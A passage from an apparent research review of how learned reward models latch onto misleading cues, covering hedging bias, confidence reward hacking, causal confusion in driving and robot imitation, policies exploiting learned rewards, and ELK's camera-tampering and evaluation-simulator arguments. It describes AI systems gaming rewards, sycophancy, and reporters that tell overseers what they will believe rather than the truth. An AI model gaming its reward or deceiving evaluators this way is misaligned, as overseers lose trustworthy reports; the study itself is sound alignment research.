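To correct this, Fein and colleagues use a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. A reward model converts a text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state h, and a final layer turns h into the score. The method has three steps:

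1. Collect hidden states for hedged and direct versions of the same answers.
2. Subtract the average state of the direct versions from that of the hedged ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that represents hedging.
3. Remove that direction from each new hidden state before computing the score: h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

Setting α to 1 removes the whole component along p. If the final layer is linear with weights v, this component contributes (p·h)(v·p) to the score. Suppose v·p is −1.5, and p·h is 2 for a hedged answer and −1 for a direct one. The component then subtracts 3 points from the hedged answer's score and adds 1.5 to the direct one's. Removing it eliminates this 4.5-point gap and leaves every other difference between the two scores unchanged. The method needs no retraining and uses labelled examples only to find the direction.

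In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues adapted the earlier test with appended scores. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer, recorded which level the reward model scored highest, and measured the correlation between this level and whether the model had picked the right answer to that question. The table gives the drop in accuracy from hedging, in percentage points, and this correlation.

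| Reward model | Drop, original | Drop, corrected | Correlation, original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The correction nearly eliminated the drop, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the leading Skywork model originally preferred the direct wording of a correct answer in 99.7% of cases where it had ranked the plain answers correctly and 98.6% where it had not. After the correction, these figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The reward model now favoured directness mainly on questions it could judge, a difference that its earlier preference for directness had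 hidden. However, about a third of the correct answers to those questions scored higher with an unnecessary hedge.

The correlations show the limits of deleting a feature that shares a cause with correctness. Completely removing the direction doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen model but cut it by more than half for the two Llama models, which had been the best calibrated. The Llama models' response to stated confidence apparently contained useful information, which the removal also deleted.

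The table gives mixed evidence on whether more capable reward models rely less on tone. The larger Skywork model built on Qwen drops less than the smaller one, as we would expect if tone substitutes for checking. But it still drops 23 points, and the weak DeBERTa model drops least of all. The comparison with DeBERTa is only suggestive, because its training data was very different from Skywork's, but it fits the view that reward models learn to penalize hedging from their labels as well as using tone to make up for poor knowledge.

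The same method reduced biases towards answer length and, less reliably, towards an answer's position in a list. It did not solve sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also made reward models less likely to correct their errors when the user was right. For Allen AI's model on MMLU, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 50% to 36%, while the share of the model's errors that a correct suggestion fixed fell from 83% to 37%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is too entangled with useful signals to be separated using a single direction. They reach a similar conclusion about a weaker bias for or against the writing styles of particular language models.

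### Scoring confidence against the facts

When a program can check the answer, training can reward confidence for matching the facts, so it doesn't need to treat confidence as evidence that the answer is right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study rewards of this kind in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The policy gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and receives f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong.

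Mehul Damani and colleagues had earlier proposed f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c², which combines a point for being right with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence, c, equals the probability of being right, p. That maximum is p², which increases with p, so the policy also gains from getting more answers right. A policy with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if it states 0.6, but only 0.2 if it claims certainty. Under PPO-C, by contrast, certainty was the best claim in a similar case.

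Small changes to the formula can remove this second incentive. A policy can always give an answer it predicts is likely wrong and state a confidence near zero, which earns a reward of about zero under each scheme below. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. It earns more than an honest attempt whenever the honest attempt has a negative expected reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on questions about supplied documents, after removing some of the documents to make the questions harder. The last three columns give the trained model's accuracy.

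| Reward | If right | If wrong | Best expected reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | p | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Brier score only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness, double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | p(2p − 1) | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness, single Brier | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p² | 63% | 42% | 20% |

With the Brier score alone, an honest attempt never earns more than giving up, and the model stopped giving correct answers. With double weight on the Brier score, an attempt has a negative expected reward when its chance of being correct is below one half, and accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions. In some of the runs where the model hacked the reward, it gave answers such as "Unknown" with zero confidence. With single weight, accuracy stayed close to what a reward for correctness alone produced.

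Tan and colleagues also found that, of the schemes they compared for calibration, rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models. That reward ignores stated confidence, so the training involved no rater or reward model biased toward confident answers. Correcting biased reward models would therefore not be enough to prevent overconfidence.

These methods need questions whose answers are clearly right or wrong. Much of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether to accept a job, has no answer that a program can check. The experiments also used models of only about two to four billion parameters.

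### From a number to a tone

A model can report accurate confidence scores and still word its answers too confidently. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", a user who goes by the wording will be wrong 30% of the time. This is a philosophical argument, but an experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports its assumption that readers go by the wording. They showed 25 people only the opening words of replies to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer about 90% of the time after a plain opening, as often as after one that expressed certainty, and looked it up about 90% of the time after a hedge.

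Misplaced confidence can also do harm after it stops. In another version of the game, new players learned after each of 50 questions whether their decision had been right. In one condition, five wrong answers among the first twenty came with confident wording, and the wording was reliable again for the remaining thirty questions. Players in that condition still scored lower in the later rounds than those who saw reliable wording throughout.

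Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a policy to attach a confidence score to each sentence. They reward scores that match how consistently the policy gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. After training, a second language model rewrites the reply with hedges that fit the scores. In human evaluations, the rewritten replies beat the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

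The rewriting happens after training, so no reward model can then push the policy back towards assured prose. But consistency measures only how often the policy repeats an answer, so a policy that makes the same mistake every time would state it confidently. To limit this, Liu and colleagues also reward correct answers and confidence that matches accuracy. Both rewards require questions with known answers.

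## Driving and robot experiments where the true goal is known

Simulated driving and robot tasks have a formula for success, which chat logs lack. Researchers can train a policy on a learned reward and then count how often it succeeds by that formula. They can also list every input the learner had and look for the one that misled it.

### The brake light

The best-known example comes from imitation learning and involves no reward model. A policy learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw, then acts on its own predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive this way. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on recordings, but only the network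 with the covered dashboard drives well on the road. The network that sees the light has learned to brake when it is on, even though braking turns on the light.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes five times for 20 frames each, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the 10 frames where the driver starts or stops braking, so it is 99% accurate, and it would be about as accurate on new recordings of the same driver. But a car that follows the rule never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the car has braked. If the car braked once by accident, the light would stay on and the car would never stop braking.

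If we treat each period of braking as one event, the dependency is reversed. If we look frame by frame, the light is an effect of earlier braking, and a common cause, such as a pedestrian in the road, produces both the earlier and the present braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) takes the frame-by-frame view and treats the hazard as the hidden confounder. In both views, switching on the light by hand would give the driver no reason to brake.

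### Why more information made the policies worse

The two cars are an illustration. De Haan and colleagues ran their tests on a simple control problem called MountainCar, a one-legged hopping robot called Hopper, and three Atari games. In place of a brake light, they showed the policy the expert's previous action, either as extra numbers in the input or as a small symbol on the game screen. Comparison policies got random noise in place of the numbers, or the game screen without the symbol. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise identical.

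All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But when the policies were run on the tasks, those given the previous action as input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the policies given the previous action scored fewer points than the comparison policies, even though their held-out error was lower.

De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in experiments by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who used the driving in the video game GTA V. A network that also saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. But when driving, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision figures varied a lot.

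The previous action predicts the next one so well that a network can fit the demonstrations without learning much about the road or the game. The expert's previous action is sensible, but once the policy takes over, the previous action is its own, so making a mistake makes it more likely to repeat that mistake.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept this account of the feedback but deny that the fault is causal. In the tests by de Haan and colleagues, the policy could see everything relevant, so ordinary imitation would learn the right rule if it had unlimited demonstrations covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert's rule. Spencer and colleagues blame limited data or an inadequate model, made worse by covariate shift, where the policy meets different situations from those in the demonstrations. In the worst case, total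 errors grow with the square of the task's length, so a drive twice as long can have four times as many errors.

Their objection seems right for these tests, but it wouldn't apply to the linear example at the start of this report, where the signal carried information about causes that the reward model couldn't see. The brake light would also carry such information if the driver saw a pedestrian whom the camera missed. Spencer and colleagues agree that such hidden causes would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data.

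### Finding the right inputs by intervention

De Haan and colleagues repair the policy by finding out which inputs it should ignore. They first train a single network on many different subsets of the inputs:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G).

X is the list of inputs, and G is a mask with a 1 for each input the network may use and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying X by G sets the forbidden inputs to zero. Training draws a new random mask each time, so the network learns a policy for every mask. Hopper has 14 inputs, which allow 16,384 masks.

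The next step is to choose among these policies, which the researchers do in one of two ways:

1. They run policies with different masks and record the total reward of each run. A linear regression estimates how much each input helps, and later runs favour the masks that look best.
2. They collect situations in which the masked policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and choose the mask that best matches the answers.

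In MountainCar and Hopper, both methods identified the true causes of the expert's actions. The first needed only tens of runs. The second needed far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger, a standard method that keeps asking the expert about situations the learner gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of questions for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper.

Masking works only if causes and misleading cues occupy separate inputs. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar inputs with a fixed rotation, performance fell. For the Atari games, they compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers meant to capture separate features. Policies with masks chosen by reward matched the comparison policies in two of the three games. Choosing masks by asking the expert did not work, probably because agreement with an expert only imperfectly predicts a high score.

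The version that worked everywhere relied on the true reward, which chatbot developers don't have. But it needed only the total reward for each of a small number of runs, so a few measurements of the real outcome might be enough to choose a mask even when there are too few to train on. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) proposes masking confusing inputs without querying an expert, by intervening on the state in which a task starts.

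Newer robot policies do not all copy their last action. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well the previous action alone predicts the next. Compared with human demonstrators, the previous action was a better predictor in older policies that output an action directly, but a much worse one in diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 diffusion policies and found that a longer history often does no harm, given enough demonstrations and a suitable network. They add that nobody has rigorously established how much causal confusion affects such policies.

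The problem looks more persistent in driving. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), systems can get competitive scores from the car's own motion and navigation instructions alone. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a test that gives a car several destinations after the same second of driving, so it can't reach them all by continuing its past motion.

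### Rewards learned from 52,326 comparisons

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, extended the study of causal confusion from copied actions to learned rewards, using three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

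Each task has a formula for the true reward. The team trained an expert policy on the task and recorded 324 attempts, replacing anywhere from none to all of the expert's actions with random ones. They paired every attempt with every other, which gave 52,326 pairs, and used the formula to label the better attempt in each. A small network learned a reward from these labels using the standard Bradley-Terry method. The team then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

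| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy of the learned reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward earned by the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

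The last two rows show that the learned reward scored the worse policy higher than the successful one in every task. The problem is therefore in the reward, because if policy training had just failed to find good behaviour, the reward would still have scored the successful policy higher.

Accuracy was high partly because many of the comparisons were probably easy. The test set had 1,770 pairs drawn from 60 attempts. If each of the six levels of randomness supplied ten attempts, 85% of the pairs compared different levels. A reward model can get many such pairs right by telling purposeful movement from flailing. The test also contained only variations on what the expert did, so it left out behavior that a policy might learn in order to raise its score.

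More comparisons raised held-out accuracy in all three tasks but substantially improved only one policy. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, from 4% to 10% in Reacher, and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. In a fourth task, in which a simulated robot called HalfCheetah runs, the medium and large data sets did produce a roughly correct reward. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as input.

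### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the arm's effort. But in the recordings, high-reward states had slightly higher joint speeds, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if this weight were 0.01 per unit of speed and speeds in the recordings differed by 5 units, speed would change the score by only 0.05 and hardly affect any comparison. But a policy that spun the arm at 500 units would gain 5 points at every step.

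The spoon went wrong for a different reason. The reward model's inputs included the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does matter. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so moving backwards, towards the patient's face, almost always helped. The model therefore learned that further back is better, instead of that closer to the mouth is better. Both rules reward the same movement until the spoon reaches the mouth. Past that point, the learned rule still rewards moving back, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and beyond.

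The arm's speed is correlated with the true reward but contributes nothing to it. The spoon's position does affect the true reward, but the reward model learned its effect incorrectly. Because neither feature is an effect of success, the experiment shows what held-out accuracy can miss but does not directly measure reversed dependencies. The failures also depend on the policy reaching states unlike the recorded ones, whereas a reversed dependency can do harm even in familiar states.

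### Extra features, noisy labels and missing information

Tien and colleagues then varied the reward model's inputs. In Reacher, removing inputs that have no part in the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the policy. The policy did worse the more of these distractors they left in. In Feeding, removing distractors did not help, because the misread position was a relevant input that had to stay.

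Removing a relevant input did more damage. When the reward model had no information about the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97% to 4%. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the main comparison, so results evidently vary between set-ups.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food. The reward model therefore needed this information to learn what counts as feeding, even though a policy could feed the patient without it.

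In Itch Scratching, the reward model had all the necessary measurements but failed to learn that scratching requires contact, movement along the skin and limited force. Adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened greatly improved the policy.

Errors in the labels also led to much worse policies, even though the reward models' held-out accuracy stayed high. The experiments simulated four kinds of user: those who choose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, those who discount the early part of an attempt, those who skip pairs in which both attempts are poor, and those who mislabel one pair in ten. The random choosers mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. For two of the four kinds of user, held-out accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

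Tien and colleagues also compared the learned rewards for Feeding directly with the true reward, using EPIC, a distance that is zero when two rewards are equivalent. They calculated it on the recorded states and separately on states that policies visited during training.

| Labels used to learn the reward | Distance on recorded states | Distance on states visited in policy training |
|---|---|---|
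| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Random errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from faulty labels matched the true reward more closely on the recordings but less closely in the situations the policy reached. Enlarging the reward model produced a similar reversal. A developer who chooses a reward model by its accuracy on recorded data can therefore end up with the worse one for training.

Two remedies did not help. The team trained a classifier to recognise the recorded states and penalised the policy for leaving them, but the policy exploited the classifier too. They also added new comparisons from the current policy over 50 rounds, but the policy still performed poorly, even though test error stayed very low. They call this second experiment preliminary, and it used only ten new attempts per round.

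### Calm water as a sign of arrival

Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark from *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024), comes closer to a reversed dependency. It has six small grid worlds, each with a misleading cue. The preference learning is "offline", meaning that the comparisons come from a fixed collection of recorded attempts.

In three of them, the agent walks to a goal square while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stands still. In successful attempts, the agent walks to the goal and stops, so calm water is an effect of having arrived:

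reaches the goal → stops → water calms.

But the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere, so a reward model that relies on the water will reward a policy for standing still in the wrong place. The other three tasks use ordinary correlates. During training, the goal or door is usually in one position, or the key the agent has to fetch is usually yellow.

The proposed remedy, IMPEC, chooses more informative comparisons. It keeps a ranked list of up to 30 attempts. At each step, it picks the attempt whose place in the ranking should reveal most about the reward model's uncertain parameters, and requests comparisons until that place is known. It then infers the remaining preferences, since an attempt that beats the tenth on the list also beats the twentieth. A full list of 30 with no ties gives 435 pairwise preferences. IMPEC and ordinary training received the same number of answers from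 the simulated user.

| Task | Misleading cue | Ordinary training | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Calm water | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | Usual place of the goal | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | Usual colour of the key | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | Usual place of the door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

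The scores are average true rewards over five runs. IMPEC scored higher in every task, but only one difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence not particularly strong. Most of the gap arose because ordinary training more often failed outright after the reward model had learned the wrong cue. In a further test with 25 runs of each method, ordinary training failed six times and IMPEC twice (p = 0.08).

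Ordinary training also caught up with enough data. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, but with 1,500 its results were about as consistent as IMPEC's. We would expect this here because the reward model's input includes the agent's position, so it can detect whether the agent has arrived without relying on the water. The recordings only have to include enough attempts that stopped in the wrong place, but Chen and colleagues had deliberately limited low-scoring attempts to 10% of the data.

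### Controlled studies from 2025 and 2026

A direct test would give a reward model two cues that predict success equally well, one that is caused by success and one that shares a cause with success, and compare how heavily the model relies on each. No later study seems to have done this.

The most careful of them uses colour and size. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, had a simulated robot pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. The test then swapped the colours. These are the accuracies of reward models that saw camera images:

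| Reward model | Colours | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | As in training | 83% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| One task at a time | Swapped | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| All four tasks together | Swapped | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| All four tasks, with reasons | Swapped | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The reward model's 5% accuracy on pulling is far worse than guessing, so it had learned to judge that task almost entirely by colour. Training on all four tasks helped because no single colour was right in all of them.

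The last row adds a sentence explaining each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a vector ψ, and the reward model represents the robot's attempt as a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part along ψ and a part at right angles to it:

φ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²)ψ + remainder.

Training makes the part along ψ account for the preference and pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both attempts. In a version where the model read the cubes' properties directly, giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs raised accuracy on swapped picking from 54% to 78%. The method depends on people stating the right reason, but a simulation supplied the reasons here. The colours are also correlates that the researchers assigned, not effects of picking up a cube.

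Recent tests of visual rewards for robots are more realistic, but they don't isolate the problem of scoring effects either. *CriticHack* (2026) compared policies trained in simulation on a learned visual reward called Robometer with policies trained on a true completion reward. Both then controlled a real robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose from 10.8% before this training to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the completion reward. Only the Robometer policy failed by acting on the wrong object in 26 of 120 rounds, and only the completion-reward policy did so in 9.

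*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes related errors in models that judge a robot's progress from video. In one recording, the robot drops a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5 raises its progress score to the maximum. In another, a robot puts flowers in a vase, and the same model's score rises each time the robot carries a flower and falls when the carrying ends, whether or not the flower stays in the vase. Carrying a flower is a step towards success, so the score here depends on something that comes before the outcome.

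## A proposal to penalise reliance on late-computed variables

De Haan and colleagues needed the true reward or an expert to find out which inputs a policy should ignore. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered a rule that would need neither, which is to penalise a model for using variables that are computed late. Effects usually come after their causes, so a system that predicts events in order should compute an effect later than its cause. If that always held, the penalty would discourage reversed dependencies without anyone having to list the misleading signals. Christiano and colleagues also found a case in which the rule fails.

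### The diamond and the two reporters

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the room through a camera, but they can't follow most of the actions the system might take. The system therefore uses a learned model that predicts the video that would follow from the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would be rated highly.

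The model that predicts the judgements is a reward model, and it relies on a downstream signal:

diamond in the room → picture of the diamond → good rating.

The search may find actions that produce the picture without the diamond, for example by tampering with the camera. But to predict correctly what a hacked camera will show, the predictor must represent the hacking somewhere in its internal variables. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information with a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads those variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in situations people can't judge.

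Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator finds the variables that represent the diamond's location and puts them into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and the training data contain no such cases. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better, because it makes the same mistakes. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains that extra cameras don't solve the problem either, because a human simulator can predict their readings too.

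The human simulator has a reversed dependency because it infers the diamond's presence from an effect of that presence. More labels of the same kind won't remove this dependency, so Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that depends on how a reporter arrives at its answers.

### Charging for late variables

For this purpose, they picture the predictor as working through a large network of linked variables, roughly in the order in which events happen. The penalty then has three parts:

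1. Put the predictor's variables in the order in which it computes them. The predicted video comes last, because the predictor has no reason to continue once it has the video.
2. Let the reporter choose which variables to read, and charge it for all the computation the predictor needed to reach them.
3. Charge the reporter for its own computation as well. Otherwise it could read only the earliest variables and redo the rest of the predictor's work for free.

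Training then minimises

error in the answers + λ × (computation to reach the variables + reporter's own computation),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the pseudocode, the two charges become one. The reporter gets the early video, the actions and the random numbers that the predictor used, and it pays for everything it recomputes from them.

A theft example shows why this penalty should favour the direct translator. A robber puts up a fake screen that shows the diamond, then steals the real one. Much later the screen rips, and people watching the video realise that the diamond has gone. Both reporters correctly answer that the diamond is not in the room, but the direct translator can do so earlier. To use invented numbers, suppose the theft happens at minute 10, the screen rips at minute 50, and each simulated minute takes one unit of computation. The direct translator needs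 10 units plus its own work. The human simulator needs 50 plus its own work, because it must simulate up to the rip to determine whether people will notice. The direct translator therefore uses less computation unless its own work takes at least 40 units more than the human simulator's.

That can happen if the predictor tracks atoms, because finding a diamond among them may take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues had already rejected a simple penalty on the reporter's computation partly for this reason. The penalty on late variables helps because each further step of a very large predictor also takes a lot of computation.

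### The robber who tampers first

Under such a penalty, a reporter benefits from stopping as soon as it is sure enough of the answer. Ideally it would answer "yes" only after finding good reason to think that the diamond will be in the room. But it can often stop sooner if it also accepts good reason to think that people will *believe* the diamond is in the room. This shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy in training, where people's beliefs are correct, so training will favour it if it occasionally saves some computation. For example, the camera might freeze on a picture of the diamond on a night when nobody comes near the vault. The reporter could then correctly answer "yes" without simulating the rest of the night.

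Now suppose a robber hacks the camera at minute 5 so that it will always show the diamond, and decides at minute 10 whether to steal it. The hack settles what people will believe before the robber has decided what happens to the diamond. A reporter with the shortcut stops at minute 5 and answers that the diamond is safe, even if the robber later takes it. The vault's own search might also choose this kind of tampering, because it gets a favourable answer from the reporter.

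Before the hacking, the picture depended on the diamond. Afterwards the two have separate causes:

hacked camera → picture → people's belief

robber's decision → diamond's location

Hacking the camera intervenes on the downstream signal, which makes the signal misleading and also lets the predictor determine it early. The penalty uses lateness to identify effects, but an effect has to come late only while its usual cause still produces it. In the torn-screen theft, the penalty worked because the robber's intervention was imperfect and left a clue that appeared late.

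This counterexample shows that the strategy can fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a strategy once they find one plausible failure. They still thought such penalties gave the direct translator a meaningful advantage. A reporter that takes shortcuts might still need to translate honestly when no shortcut is available, and developers might then be able to extract the honest part. They thought there was a less than 50% chance that the penalties could be improved enough to make this typical.

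### Variations from the 2022 contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where the three had written their report, offered prizes for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. Several proposals limited what the reporter could read without relying on the order of computation:

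| Restriction | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The reporter chooses its variables and pays for each one | It may take fewer variables to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true |
| The reporter reads a fixed set of variables for each question | The predictor may not keep a given fact in a predictable place |
| The reporter gets a random subset of variables | If human simulation needs far fewer variables, almost any subset that allows translation also allows simulation |
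| Another model first compresses the predictor's state | The best compression may itself work by simulating what people would believe |

The contest organisers said the problem in the first row was almost exactly the robber counterexample. They were less sure about compression, because a compressor that simulates people's beliefs might need too much computation to be practical.

Abram Demski proposed testing causal direction more directly by changing the predictor's state just enough to switch the reporter's answer to one question, rerunning everything computed after that point, and asking people whether the reporter's other answers still make sense together. If the change removes the diamond, for instance, later answers should be consistent with an empty pedestal. However, a dishonest reporter could treat one small part of the predictor's state as a code for the hypothetical situation being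 tested, and give the answers people would expect in that situation. Changing the code would then be a smaller edit than removing the diamond from the predictor's simulation, so a procedure that looks for the smallest edit would change the code instead.

### What carries over to reward models

A chat log shows the order of events, so developers can stop a reward model from reading anything after the policy's reply, such as the user's thanks. This time limit still leaves signals in the reply itself, such as the misplaced farewells of Meta's chatbot. The farewell, like the picture from the hacked camera, became an early signal once something other than success produced it.

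The penalty on computation is harder to apply to reward models for text. The vault's predictor simulates events, so it presumably computes where the diamond is before it computes the picture. A reward model for text reads a finished reply and doesn't have to reconstruct what led to the conversation's outcome. It can probably recognise "bye" with very little computation, whereas checking whether a recipe works takes much more. Penalising late layers could then strengthen the reliance on farewells. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the labels contain no errors. If people predictably approve of some false answers, a reward model predicts their labels more accurately by giving those answers high scores, and the penalty has to outweigh that gain.

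In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether earlier layers are a better source of the truth. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when it was "Bob". When the task was addition, for example, Bob accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. They then trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a single layer's internal values) on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's.

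Probes on middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer when the model's output did not. Probes on later layers were less predictable, and very early layers contained little information. The team therefore used the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance on familiar data. At that layer, the best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. It recovered 75% when the probe was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones.

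These results give some support to reading from earlier layers, but the models also had to answer correctly for Alice, which favoured keeping the correct answer available. Training a reward model only on approval favours this less. In other tests, depth separates knowledge from output less clearly. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used probes to detect whether a model represents a maths problem as solvable and whether it will say that the problem is solvable. In most of the models, both kinds of probe worked best in the middle-to-late layers.

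### The 2026 impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem using causal influence diagrams. It defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most likely. Its version of the human simulator is an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator, either a person or an automated system, would consider correct.

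They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the evaluator is predictably wrong on 5% of questions, an agent that knows all the answers and reports them honestly scores 95%, while an evaluation simulator scores 100%. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because an agent can't learn to reproduce them.

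The main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code correctly in training but would miss subtle faults in code designed to deceive. In the proof, an agent can aim to give either the true answer or the evaluator's answer. The two answers always match in training, so an agent with either goal performs optimally there. If the training method doesn't favour one optimal agent over another, it may produce the one that aims for the evaluator's answer, and that agent will be dishonest about the deceptive code.

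Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. The conclusion follows quickly from assuming this indifference. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce a dishonest agent.

Other assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice, such as that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. The result about mistakes in training also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing in the environment except its score. Chatbots don't meet this condition, because a reply can win approval by changing what the user believes.

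### Ways around the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to a training method that reliably prefers honest agents over others that score equally well. The penalty on late variables was meant to create such a preference. It depends on how a reporter computes its answers, not only on what they are, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, and the case against it still rests on the robber example. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to provide feedback in training.

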